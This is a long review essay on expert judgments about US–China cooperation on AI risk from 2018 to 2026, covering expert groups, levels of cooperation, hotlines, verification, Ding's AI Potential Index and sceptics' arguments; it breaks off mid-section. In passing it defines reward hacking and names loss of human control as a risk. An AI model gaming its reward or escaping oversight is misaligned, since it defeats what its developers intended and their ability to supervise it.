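# Expert judgments on US–China cooperation on AI risk, 2018 to 2026

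## The experts, the question and the terms

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each treats the other as its main competitor. Since 2018, specialists on China and on AI policy have disagreed about whether the two governments could still work together against severe AI risk, meaning large-scale harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident, loss of human control or military escalation. In November 2026, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump said the two would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), no one had yet announced what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

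Experts interpret announcements like this one very differently, partly because they have different information and partly because they mean different things by "cooperation".

### Who the experts are

China specialists are researchers or former officials with expertise in Chinese politics, policy or technology. Most of them read Chinese sources in the original, and many work at American think tanks and universities. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, summarizes a Chinese report for readers who don't know Chinese, as he does most weeks in his newsletter. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, runs a China AI Initiative that draws on Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data.

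Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at Carnegie, gave an example of what such work yields in a May 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He had compared the 2024 and 2025 versions of a Chinese framework on AI risks, noticed that misuse and loss of control had become more prominent, and asked people involved why. They told him that the topic was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought of it. He could not have learned this from the documents alone. Even so, Sheehan could say little about the top of the Chinese system. People who deal with different parts of the bureaucracy had given him conflicting accounts of how officials reacted to news of Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that finds unknown weaknesses in software.

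Scholars in China form a related group. Xiao wrote *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) as deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. An event transcript from the Washington think tank Brookings (2025) lists three people from that centre on a panel with two experts from US institutions, one of them the director of wargaming at the Hoover Institution at Stanford. The scholars in China know the country's policy world from the inside, but readers have to allow for limits on what people in their position can publish.

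AI safety and governance researchers start from the technology. They work at AI companies, universities and organisations such as GovAI, which studies how societies should govern AI, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that follows safety work in China. They know first-hand how developers test models and how the tests fall short, and some of them know Chinese scientists from years of unofficial meetings. The scientists they meet are a biased sample, since a Chinese scientist who chooses to attend a meeting on catastrophic risk is probably more worried about it than the official Beijing would send to negotiate. Washington may also hear little of what these researchers learn. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes these researchers and the people who brief congressional committees on AI as working in largely separate professional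 worlds.

Former US negotiators know how talks between officials go in practice. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who is now a fellow at GovAI, can list the ways talks with Beijing have broken down. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, draws on his time leading US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, recalled in the ChinaTalk conversation that Beijing was at first unreceptive to the Biden team on AI safety but later concluded that the subject had little downside.

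Former negotiators have little experience of AI talks in particular. The two governments held one official AI dialogue under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and Xiao points out that more than two years then passed without another. So former negotiators argue mostly from precedents in military hotlines, climate, cyber theft and arms control. They and the safety researchers disagree about, among other things, how well those precedents apply to AI.

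The groups overlap. Kimmel, for example, moved from diplomacy to GovAI. An expert's group gives a fair idea of the evidence they use, but their conclusions are much harder to predict from it.

### What "cooperation" covers

The word stretches from a meeting to a treaty. It helps to think of a ladder with five rungs, each of which generally asks more of the two sides than the one below:

1. Talking about AI risk at all.
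2. Sharing information about the dangers each side sees and how it tests for them.
3. Warning the other side quickly when something has gone wrong.
4. Stating common norms, which each side then follows on its own account.
5. Accepting limits on what each side may build or do, in a form that the other side can check.

Official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, are meetings between serving government representatives. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scholars, scientists and retired officials who have no authority to commit their governments. Track 1.5 includes both these people and serving officials. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West.

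People in unofficial dialogues can say more because they do not hold office. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects both official and unofficial joint statements. The signatories of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, including the US and China, acknowledged that substantial risks "may arise" from misuse or from problems of control. In the same year the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series, called on leading developers to devote a third of their AI research and development to safety, though the participants had no power to make them do so.

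Official talks carry authority, but the officials who take part may lack technical skill. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reviews the US agencies with a stake in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on their release or conducting diplomacy with China about the risks. It describes a similar problem in Beijing. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui and colleagues respond by dividing the work. Governments would take the questions closest to national security, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. Discussions on technical standards would cover reliability and adversarial testing, industry would handle the tracing of AI-generated content, and Track 2 would take up untried ideas.

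Advocates of sharing information generally have something modest in mind. Scott Singer, who co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative, proposes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the two sides compare how they organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. He would have both sides withhold some things, including the prompts they use to draw sensitive data out of a model and specialist knowledge in fields like biology. The reason, as Sheehan explained on ChinaTalk, is that learning how to test a model for a capability may indirectly help someone build it.

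A confidence-building measure is a limited step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other without changing either side's weapons or models. Arrangements for warnings, such as a hotline or a notification rule, are typical examples. Soon after the Geneva meeting, Ruhl (2024) argued for a hotline in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, drawing on earlier tools for managing risk between rivals. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* gives examples of when officials might need one: an autonomous system malfunctions, thieves spread the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained system), or a compromised AI attacks infrastructure in several countries at once. It argues that the existing lines between the capitals lack the speed, expertise, protocols and resilience needed in such cases.

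An existing line can also go unanswered. Kimmel recalls that during the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans again in November, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working.

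Norms can be easy to agree on when each side would have followed them anyway. In 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had gone further and agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks contained this. An unwritten understanding known from one side's account is a weak norm, though it still commits that side in public. The steps on the ladder also need not happen in order, since the leaders had stated a norm about nuclear weapons nearly two years before their governments agreed on an incident channel.

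The top rung depends on verification, the ways in which each side can check that the other keeps an agreement. Whether a promise can be checked depends largely on what it covers. In 2015 the two governments promised not to support cyber theft of trade secrets carried out "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Kimmel counts this among the failures because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Proposals for AI therefore tend to focus on things that are easier to count. Plan A, which Kimmel criticises as wide-eyed, would have both countries declare their computing power and pause the training of new models by 2029. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls only for a serious official conversation about slowing the most advanced development, though that conversation would still be about the top rung.

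Experts who seem to contradict each other are sometimes discussing different levels of cooperation. McGuire writes that an effective agreement on AI safety is "unattainable" as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for cheating. He adds that neither side could verify an agreement and that China would be unlikely to keep one. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, are hopeful and explicitly reject McGuire's approach. From these statements alone, they seem to be on opposite sides.

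But McGuire is discussing limits on what China may develop, while MacCarthy and Schonander are discussing regular exchanges between technical experts, without bargaining. Most of their disagreement disappears when their views on the same kind of cooperation are compared. McGuire accepts a dialogue confined to safety and thinks it could prepare the way for later negotiations. MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the talks to produce a treaty or even shared norms, and would postpone red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. They criticize McGuire for aiming too high, and quote his phrase about constraints on China's AI from a passage in which he says that Beijing is far less likely to accept them.

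McGuire's position still differs from that of MacCarthy and Schonander. McGuire wants Washington to tighten its export controls, the rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and remote computing, so that a China further behind will have reason to accept limits. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want safety talks to become another way to hold back Chinese capabilities.

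A single expert can also give different answers about different kinds of cooperation, so sorting experts into optimists and pessimists can leave out part of their views. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he had very low expectations of a grand bargain or of a hotline that each side would answer immediately, but he also recommended putting effort into working-level conversations about how to test models.

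### Feasibility and value

Calling cooperation on a topic "promising" can mean either that it would help a great deal or that it might actually happen. Kimmel separated the two for a 2026 poll of experts. He defined feasibility as the chance that a dialogue between the governments leads to meaningful progress on a topic, given the many ways US–China dialogues fail. He defined value as the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

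A proposal's value and its feasibility can differ widely. For example, a verified limit on training dangerous systems might be worth a great deal but have little prospect of acceptance, while a joint statement in favour of safe AI is easy to obtain and may change nothing. After China specialists returned from the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* judged that proposals about loss of human control were unlikely to win support there and that work against bad actors in the cyber, biological and chemical fields might do better. This is a judgment about feasibility, not about which danger is greater, so a safety researcher could accept it and still think loss of control the more important subject.

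A low estimate of feasibility also doesn't settle whether to try. Two experts might both give some limit a one-in-ten chance of success and still disagree about whether to pursue it. One may think the attempt well worth a few meetings because success would matter so much. The other may object that the attempt itself could do harm. Kimmel, for example, reports that China hawks worry that drawn-out negotiations delay any change to the status quo, and that in some areas Beijing wants exactly that delay.

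Feasibility also varies by topic, so a single figure for "cooperation" means little. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey report on American public opinion, asked about several governance problems separately. Respondents rated cooperation on value alignment, the task of making AI systems act in line with human values, as the most likely, at an average of 48%. They were members of the public with no special knowledge of either government, so the survey is more useful as an example of asking about each topic separately than as evidence of how likely cooperation is.

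### Four periods, three positions

The years from 2018 to 2020 were a time of hope for engagement. Zheng's *China-US relations* cites calls for joint norms on AI from Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, then president of Brookings. Decoupling, the deliberate reduction of technological and economic ties, overlapped with those hopes from 2019 and was the main trend until 2023, as Washington restricted sales of advanced chips and Beijing suspended several dialogues over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The first official AI talks came in 2023 and 2024, with the meeting in Geneva and the leaders' statement on nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office in 2025. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) noted that April that his administration had not indicated whether it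 would continue them. In May 2026, the two leaders agreed to renew them.

Washington calls the renewed talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry still uses "artificial intelligence" in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Three positions on cooperation gained support one after another over these years, and all still have defenders. Supporters of engagement hold that the two countries share enough of the danger to build common rules. Sceptics hold that rivalry rules out any cooperation that matters. A middle group expects the rivalry to continue and looks for narrow cooperation within it, on a few risks that neither government wants to run.

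## The case for engagement made in 2018 to 2020

The case for engagement began as a complaint about how Americans talked about China. Hass and Balin, in *US-China Relations in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, noted near-daily references to the Cold War and frequent comparisons to an arms race. Several researchers thought this picture was wrong in ways that mattered for policy, but they wrote much less about what the two governments should do together. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, and Gregory Allen, in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), gave two of the fullest accounts of Chinese thinking, but neither proposed a plan for cooperation. Detailed proposals did not appear until the end of 2019.

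### Four beliefs about Chinese AI

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought foreigners had misread the plan and the effort behind it. He drew on his own translations of Chinese policy texts, industry statistics, and conversations with people who had consulted with Chinese companies and institutions. He disputed four beliefs: that the plan started Chinese AI policy, that Beijing ran the whole effort from the top, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics or safety.

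The first error was the easiest to correct. Tianjin's city government had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan appeared, and Beijing had added AI to its list of scientific "megaprojects" that February.

Ding countered the second claim by describing ministries competing for control. An earlier plan had put four agencies in charge of advancing the AI industry, but the State Council wanted an office under just one of them, the science ministry. By the time this office opened four months later, 15 government offices shared the work. Companies, university laboratories and local governments also had their own aims.

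Because China's system is divided, foreigners hoping to engage with China can find people inside the system who already partly agree with them, but they can't assume those people will win the argument at home.

Ding also found that Chinese planners watched Washington closely. The Chinese military put more money into AI after the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy in 2014, and some analysts thought that the drafters of the 2017 plan had studied the Obama administration's reports on AI. Ding hypothesised that China saw AI strategy partly as a contest with the United States, and that the United States could shape China's approach in some respects. The second hypothesis would be a reason to engage, but the evidence doesn't favour it over the first, because a country that sees itself in a contest would also study its rival's strategy. Ding warned in a footnote that he might be assuming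 that Chinese officials respond to events as Americans would.

### Was China winning?

To test the third belief, Ding built an "AI Potential Index", which estimates a country's share of the world's AI capabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. He chose four drivers of AI development and one or more measurable proxies for each. He expressed each proxy as a percentage of the world total, averaged the proxies for each driver, and then averaged the four drivers with equal weight.

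| Driver | What Ding measured | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of the semiconductor market (2015); funding for makers of one type of AI chip (2017) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users (2016) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | Number of AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference (2015) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies (2017); investment in them (2012–2016); funding for AI start-ups (2017) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
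| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China scored about half as much as the United States on Ding's index. Ding called the index a first cut and trusted the relative sizes of the scores more than the exact numbers.

The proxy for data is probably the weakest. Ding counted phone users because he could not find comparable figures for the data available in the United States, and data was the only driver on which China led. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, believed that data would be decisive. Ding calculated that data would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to match the United States. His scores imply a little more than five times, so the American lead could withstand a heavier weighting of data than he claimed.

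Ding's finding of a US lead was less secure on commercial strength. Chinese start-ups took 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11.3% a year before, but Ding averaged this figure with older ones. Had he scored the commercial sector on 2017 start-up funding alone, China would have led on that driver. The United States would still have led overall, but by a much smaller margin of about 32 to 23, and China was catching up fast.

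Counts of experts varied too. Ding cited estimates of about 79,000 in the United States and 39,000 in China. A year later, Allen cited counts of 28,536 and 18,232 from a Tsinghua University study, which also found a proportionally much wider gap among top researchers (5,518 to 977). According to his CNAS report, Chinese officials and executives believed they had largely closed the gap with the United States in AI research and commercial products. Allen agreed that China was among the leading countries in AI, with caveats about talent, software and chips, and expected it to narrow the remaining gaps. Ding was more sceptical, and in June 2019 he told the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China was not poised to overtake the United States in AI.

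The two men's disagreement matters for engagement because an American who thinks the US is comfortably ahead can accept more exchange with Chinese researchers than one who thinks it is about to lose. Ding added that both countries gained from their ties. American companies sold AI hardware in China, and researchers from the two countries wrote papers together. Between 2016 and 2017, US-backed equity deals with Chinese AI start-ups rose from 5 to 20, and Chinese-backed deals with American ones rose from 19 to 31. This part of the case is weaker now because it relied on commercial openness that the two governments soon began to cut back.

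### What Ding found on safety

Ding acknowledged that his evidence against the fourth belief was mixed. In its plan, the State Council promised initial AI laws, ethical norms and some ability to assess security by 2025, and a fuller system by 2030, but gave no further detail.

Chinese institutions had few links with the Western researchers who worried most about AI. In 2017 more than 150 people attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California, which produced the Asilomar AI Principles. Only one, Andrew Ng of Baidu, worked at a Chinese institution, and he had left the company by the time Ding wrote. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had funded 37 safety researchers, but none of the work took place at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed the institute's open letter calling for a ban on autonomous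 weapons, three were at a Chinese institution, the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

These figures measure contact with one Western network, so they are a poor guide to how many Chinese researchers were worried. Ding looked for evidence of their concern in Chinese texts and meetings. In November 2017, Tencent's research institute and scholars from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published a book on AI strategy. One chapter discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Chinese researchers were also helping to translate a report on ethical design from the IEEE, an international association of engineers.

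People from the Supreme People's Court, Tsinghua's law school and Tencent attended a seminar to launch the book, and they disagreed. Tsinghua's law dean thought society should embrace AI and not worry about it too much. The head of a Beijing institute for communication law wanted scholars to take up the legal and policy problems early. Ding noted that other Chinese AI leaders dismissed calls for regulation altogether.

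He claimed only that substantive discussion of safety was "emerging". Much of that discussion was about Western documents, so it is better evidence that ideas were reaching China than that Chinese experts had independently come to fear the same dangers.

The Tencent book also gave a strategic reason for taking up safety. It called for China to go from follower to leader in AI ethics and regulation, which it described as a way to seize the strategic high ground. Ding thought that AI might be the first technology for which China set international standards. A new international committee on AI standards already had a chair from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and would hold its first meeting in Beijing. Both choices had been hard fought. An interest in safety could therefore lead China to compete with the United States over who writes the rules as easily as it could lead the two countries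 to work together.

### What Allen heard in China

Allen went to China four times in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, leaders of military AI research, think tank experts and executives. He learned what Chinese officials said when an American asked them about AI and war, evidence that Ding, working mostly from documents, did not have.

Many of them sounded worried. One official feared that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", because states may attack more readily when they risk machines instead of soldiers. Others expected misperception and accidental escalation because there were no clear norms for using AI systems. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, told a large conference in Beijing that July that countries should cooperate to head off the threat. In September 2018 CAICT published a white paper that urged the Chinese government to avoid AI arms races.

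The most forthcoming person Allen quoted, a senior scholar from a military think tank, privately backed "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for cybersecurity and military robots. He also named verification as the main obstacle, because AI is cheap, spreads easily and "cannot be monitored easily".

At the same time, China was building autonomous weapons. In October 2018 a major general in the office of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, said China would use intelligent technology to narrow the gap with advanced militaries. A day later an executive of one of the country's largest defence companies predicted that autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025 and that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields. A military university had set up two AI research centres that year, each with more than 100 staff. Chinese companies were already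 exporting armed drones with considerable autonomy.

Allen did not conclude that the worried officials were lying. In his CNAS report he pointed out that countries have often lamented an arms race while energetically taking part in it. He thought Beijing's actions were a better test, and cited a position paper that China submitted to the United Nations in April 2018. The paper supported a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that Allen thought a ban would be unnecessary and useless. China could take credit for supporting restrictions while continuing to develop the systems that mattered. Allen called this the strongest sign that China might be insincere.

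The treaty proposal is a single case, and it concerns weapons rather than the wider dangers of advanced AI. It is still more informative than the conversations, because a government commits itself to something when it formally proposes a treaty.

Allen partly acknowledged the limits of his sample. He called any generalisation about China's leaders "inherently presumptuous" and noted that Fu Ying played an important role in advancing Chinese interests with American think tanks. Although he had heard many calls for cooperation, he wanted Washington to learn as much about Chinese AI as Beijing knew about American AI, and to spend most of its effort on its own competitiveness.

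### From the race metaphor to proposals

Other writers criticized the race metaphor itself. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Ding did so in *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 review essay in *Foreign Affairs* whose subtitle refers to "the Dangers of Zero-Sum Thinking". Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, had made a related argument in April 2018 in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*. She compared AI to electricity and the steam engine and thought that its effects on economies and societies could reach much further than its use in weapons. But she still regarded AI as a strategic technology, and the failure of norms for cyberspace made her doubt that norms for AI would fare well.

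Pascal and Hwang (2019) wrote after the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a Democratic debate that the United States was losing an AI arms race to China. They recommended a mix of competition and cooperation. Few people would reject this mix outright, but they disagree about which activities belong in each category.

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued that people often underestimate how much of the distrust between East Asia and the West comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement. They accepted that some differences are fundamental but thought the two sides could often agree on practical steps without agreeing on the values behind them. They suggested translating key documents, exchanging researchers and setting research agendas on cross-cultural topics. These measures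 are cheap, and universities can carry out many of them without waiting for a summit. However, they can only repair distrust that comes from misunderstanding, and two governments that understand each other may still want incompatible things.

Kania and Andrew Imbrie, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), set out the fullest plan for engagement between governments in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*. They were mainly concerned that the armed forces of the United States, China and Russia would rush unsafe or untested systems into service to get ahead of one another. Their example was Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could navigate on its own and that Russia reportedly planned to deploy by 2027.

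CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, a shorter version of the argument, proposes that the countries first set common definitions of core concepts and be more open about how they design and use military AI. Researchers could then review the existing literature together and work on low-sensitivity topics, such as standards for checking the safety of self-driving vehicles.

Unofficial dialogues would cover technical problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and how people can supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. Discussions of testing might later move into talks between the militaries, and AI safety could be added to existing US–China and US–Russia dialogues on cyber and nuclear issues.

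The countries would consider sharing research that helps to prevent accidents only if all this worked. The precedent was the permissive action link, a coded lock that guards against the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States developed these locks during the Cold War and offered to share them. The logic applies quite well to AI, since a country can benefit when its rival's weapons are harder to set off by mistake. But the offer is evidence only of American willingness to share, and it is unclear what Beijing would accept or offer in return.

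Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, picks out two more precedents from the longer paper. These are Apollo–Soyuz, the joint American and Soviet space mission of 1975, and the Open Skies Treaty, whose members could fly over one another's territory to observe military activity. Gupta also lists the paper's working rules, drawn from past dialogues: begin with small and concrete problems, insist on reciprocity, use multilateral meetings when bilateral ones get stuck, and measure whether unofficial dialogues achieve anything. Brookings and Tsinghua have convened one such unofficial dialogue, Track 2 talks on AI and national security, since October 2019, according to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

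Imbrie and Kania acknowledged that work to make AI more reliable reduces the danger of accidents but may also let a rival field AI weapons sooner and make them more effective. They did not resolve this problem, and no one has since. In January 2025, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* still looked for topics that carry less of this risk. It judged that talks on non-technical matters, such as frameworks for managing risk or the experience of running a safety institute, were less likely than technical talks to help China advance its AI.

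The shorter CSET article adds three worries: sharing could be one-sided, Chinese intelligence might exploit the meetings, and any dialogue on AI ethics and safety would have to confront China's use of facial recognition against Uighurs in Xinjiang.

### From expert discussion to state willingness

These works show that Chinese experts discuss AI safety, but this implies that the Chinese state would cooperate on it only if several other things are true. The experts have to mean what they tell foreigners, and mean roughly what the foreigners mean by "safety". They need influence over the people who decide. Those people have to care enough about the danger to give something up, and they have to prefer an arrangement with Washington to rules of their own.

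CSET observed that Chinese work on making AI "controllable" appears to cover social stability as well as technical reliability. American and Chinese experts could therefore agree that AI must remain under control while the Americans meant preventing accidents and the Chinese also meant preventing unrest. This supports Imbrie and Kania's proposal to start with definitions, but it also means that a count of Chinese papers on safety would overstate the common ground.

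The inference is weakest on how much influence these scholars had. After describing the disagreements at the book launch, Ding wrote that assessing the relative influence of the different opinions would be an important task, but he left it for later. His account of competing ministries suggests that the task is hard, since a CAICT scholar may speak for one of 15 offices or for none. He also noted that the central party apparatus makes the final decisions on military AI, and the scholars at the launch were far removed from it.

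This difficulty also exists in the United States. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals. A Chinese analyst who counted the American professors backing open letters in 2018 would have learned very little about which agreements the Trump administration was willing to sign.

The evidence on China's priorities was not encouraging either. Ding concluded that economic benefit was the main immediate reason for China's pursuit of AI. Allen believed that China's leaders, including Xi, saw leadership in AI as critical to military and economic power. These judgments do not rule out cooperation, but they suggest that Beijing would resist slowing its AI development, as the more ambitious forms of cooperation would require.

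Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of assuming that China would refuse every agreement because it is pursuing military AI. Arms control has usually involved countries that were still arming. Allen's remark about countries that lament the races they run applies here too, since a government may build a weapon because it expects its rival to build one, even if it would prefer that neither did.

I think the evidence from 2018 to 2020 gave good grounds to expect that Beijing would let its scholars, and perhaps its officials, discuss definitions, testing and the risk of escalation, but almost none to expect that it would accept limits that others could check.

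Writers in this period dealt with the gap in different ways. Ding left the question of influence open, and Allen looked to China's conduct at the United Nations. Imbrie and Kania thought that how much each country cares about safety when it fields weapons deserved study, but was outside the scope of their paper. They proposed trying small exchanges and seeing whether the other side reciprocated.

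This step-by-step approach is a sensible way to learn about a government whose intentions outsiders can't judge, but the early steps are easy. A country gives up nothing by agreeing on definitions, so its agreement is little evidence of whether it would later share research or accept a limit. The US government was also badly placed to learn from the attempt because, as CSET pointed out in 2020, no single office appeared to track the dialogues already under way.

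## The case that rivalry rules cooperation out

Sceptics can answer those who want to start with small steps by pointing out that Washington and Beijing had already tried them on other subjects, with poor results. Their 2015 promise about cyber theft did not last. Beijing suspended a set of dialogues in 2022, and its military left a crisis hotline unanswered in 2023. The American chip rules of October 2022 had also made AI itself part of the dispute. *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) quotes Bill Drexel, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and now at the Hudson Institute, who spoke of "something close to economic war". In September 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) still described the prevailing assumption as being that cooperation on frontier AI risks was impossible.

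Five separate arguments support that assumption. People often run them together, but they rest on different evidence and sometimes point to different policies.

### Beijing gains by prolonging talks

Talks can harm one side by delaying measures it would otherwise have taken. A government that likes the status quo can agree to meet, send people with no authority to settle anything, and then agree to meet again, while the other side holds back. Drexel suggested in 2023 that China might have joined discussions of AI safety partly to gain time for its own AI development. After the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, Kuo Yu-jen, who directs an institute of China studies at a Taiwanese university, thought Xi had achieved his goal, to "keep dragging things out and keep talking" (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026).

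Drexel also relayed a common complaint from American diplomats. They say that they try to handle shared problems, such as climate change, space debris and biological risks, separately from the rivalry, but that China keeps subordinating these problems to its wider contest with the United States.

The best evidence for this complaint comes from 2022. After Pelosi visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, China suspended talks on climate change and a series of military and law enforcement dialogues. As Kimmel points out, Beijing had also pulled back from contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese jet collided in 2001. It took until November 2023 for Biden and Xi to agree to restore defence policy talks, maritime consultations and telephone links between commanders, as Carnegie scholars noted at the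 time.

Climate is the most important example because Beijing used the climate talks to punish Washington over an unrelated issue, even though warming harms both countries. AI talks are vulnerable to the same treatment. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's side of the earlier official AI talks. China seemed to regard those talks, like the climate talks, partly as a "cooperation pillar" of the wider relationship. If so, Beijing has a reason to cancel them when relations worsen.

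But the suspension fits poorly with the claim that Beijing benefits from prolonging talks, since it gave up more than a year of them. The episode shows that official talks are fragile and that Beijing cares more about Taiwan than about continuing them, but it is much weaker evidence of how China behaves during talks. Unofficial meetings have also lasted better. Brookings says mutual interest kept its Track 2 dialogue with Tsinghua going through tense periods, without much mutual trust. Beijing has less reason to cancel scholars' meetings, though, because doing so would hurt Washington less.

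The talks between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen did not stop the United States from tightening its technology restrictions. A new US rule that further limited China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the day they met. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, nevertheless thought that China had gained strategic space, including on Taiwan and technology restrictions, while the United States had gained nothing.

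Other former officials, who spoke to Chow (2026) for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, valued the talks for giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. In the Washington Examiner's *Low expectations, few outcomes* (2023), David Stilwell, who ran East Asia policy at the State Department under Trump, asked whether Biden had made concessions just to get the two militaries speaking again. But Matthew Goodman, a former Obama aide, thought the meeting had produced useful results without the United States conceding much.

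Bureaucracy, as well as Chinese strategy, may explain why talks lack substance. Asia Society accepts that distrust and competition are fundamental, but argues that talks can fail even when leaders want results because the bureaucracies in both capitals are fragmented.

### Shared words mean different things

In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that AI should be "secure and controllable" and called for preventing "malicious use". An American safety researcher could endorse all of this language, but Kimmel warns that an agreement means little when the two countries define its terms differently. He cites cybersecurity, where the same terms can refer to protecting users or protecting domestic technology from foreign threats. The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both "safety" and "security". If "controllable" means free from foreign control, Beijing could honour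 an agreement on controllable AI by replacing its American suppliers.

"Malicious use" is no easier to define. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), note that Beijing's use of AI against dissidents complicates discussions of misuse. A Chinese official might consider it malicious for a dissident to write leaflets with a chatbot, while an American might apply the term to the surveillance system that identified the dissident.

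In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel divided AI competition into four domains and rated the potential for cooperation in each. He rated it "negligible" for AI as a tool of state power, which includes surveillance, censorship and policing. He rated it "low" for the norms of armed conflict and for bioethics, and "medium-low", his highest rating, for catastrophic risks.

Differences in how the two sides use terms do the most damage to general declarations. They matter less for technical work, since two teams don't have to agree on what "controllable" means to measure whether a model gives a novice usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Kimmel would therefore begin with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, and leave out censorship because he expects the two sides never to agree on it.

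Different definitions can even be a reason to meet. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do about them at home. Much work can remain even after leaders agree on wording. In 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a fairly specific idea, yet Stokes and Remler still want experts from both sides to work out how to implement it.

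### Earlier promises were not kept

Kimmel calls the two governments' 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft short-lived and unenforceable. The pledge did not cover spying for military or political purposes, so whether a theft broke it depended on the hacker's motive. A stolen jet engine design, for example, might be useful to both an air force and a state-owned aircraft maker, and an investigator who traces the theft to China still can't show which of them it was meant for.

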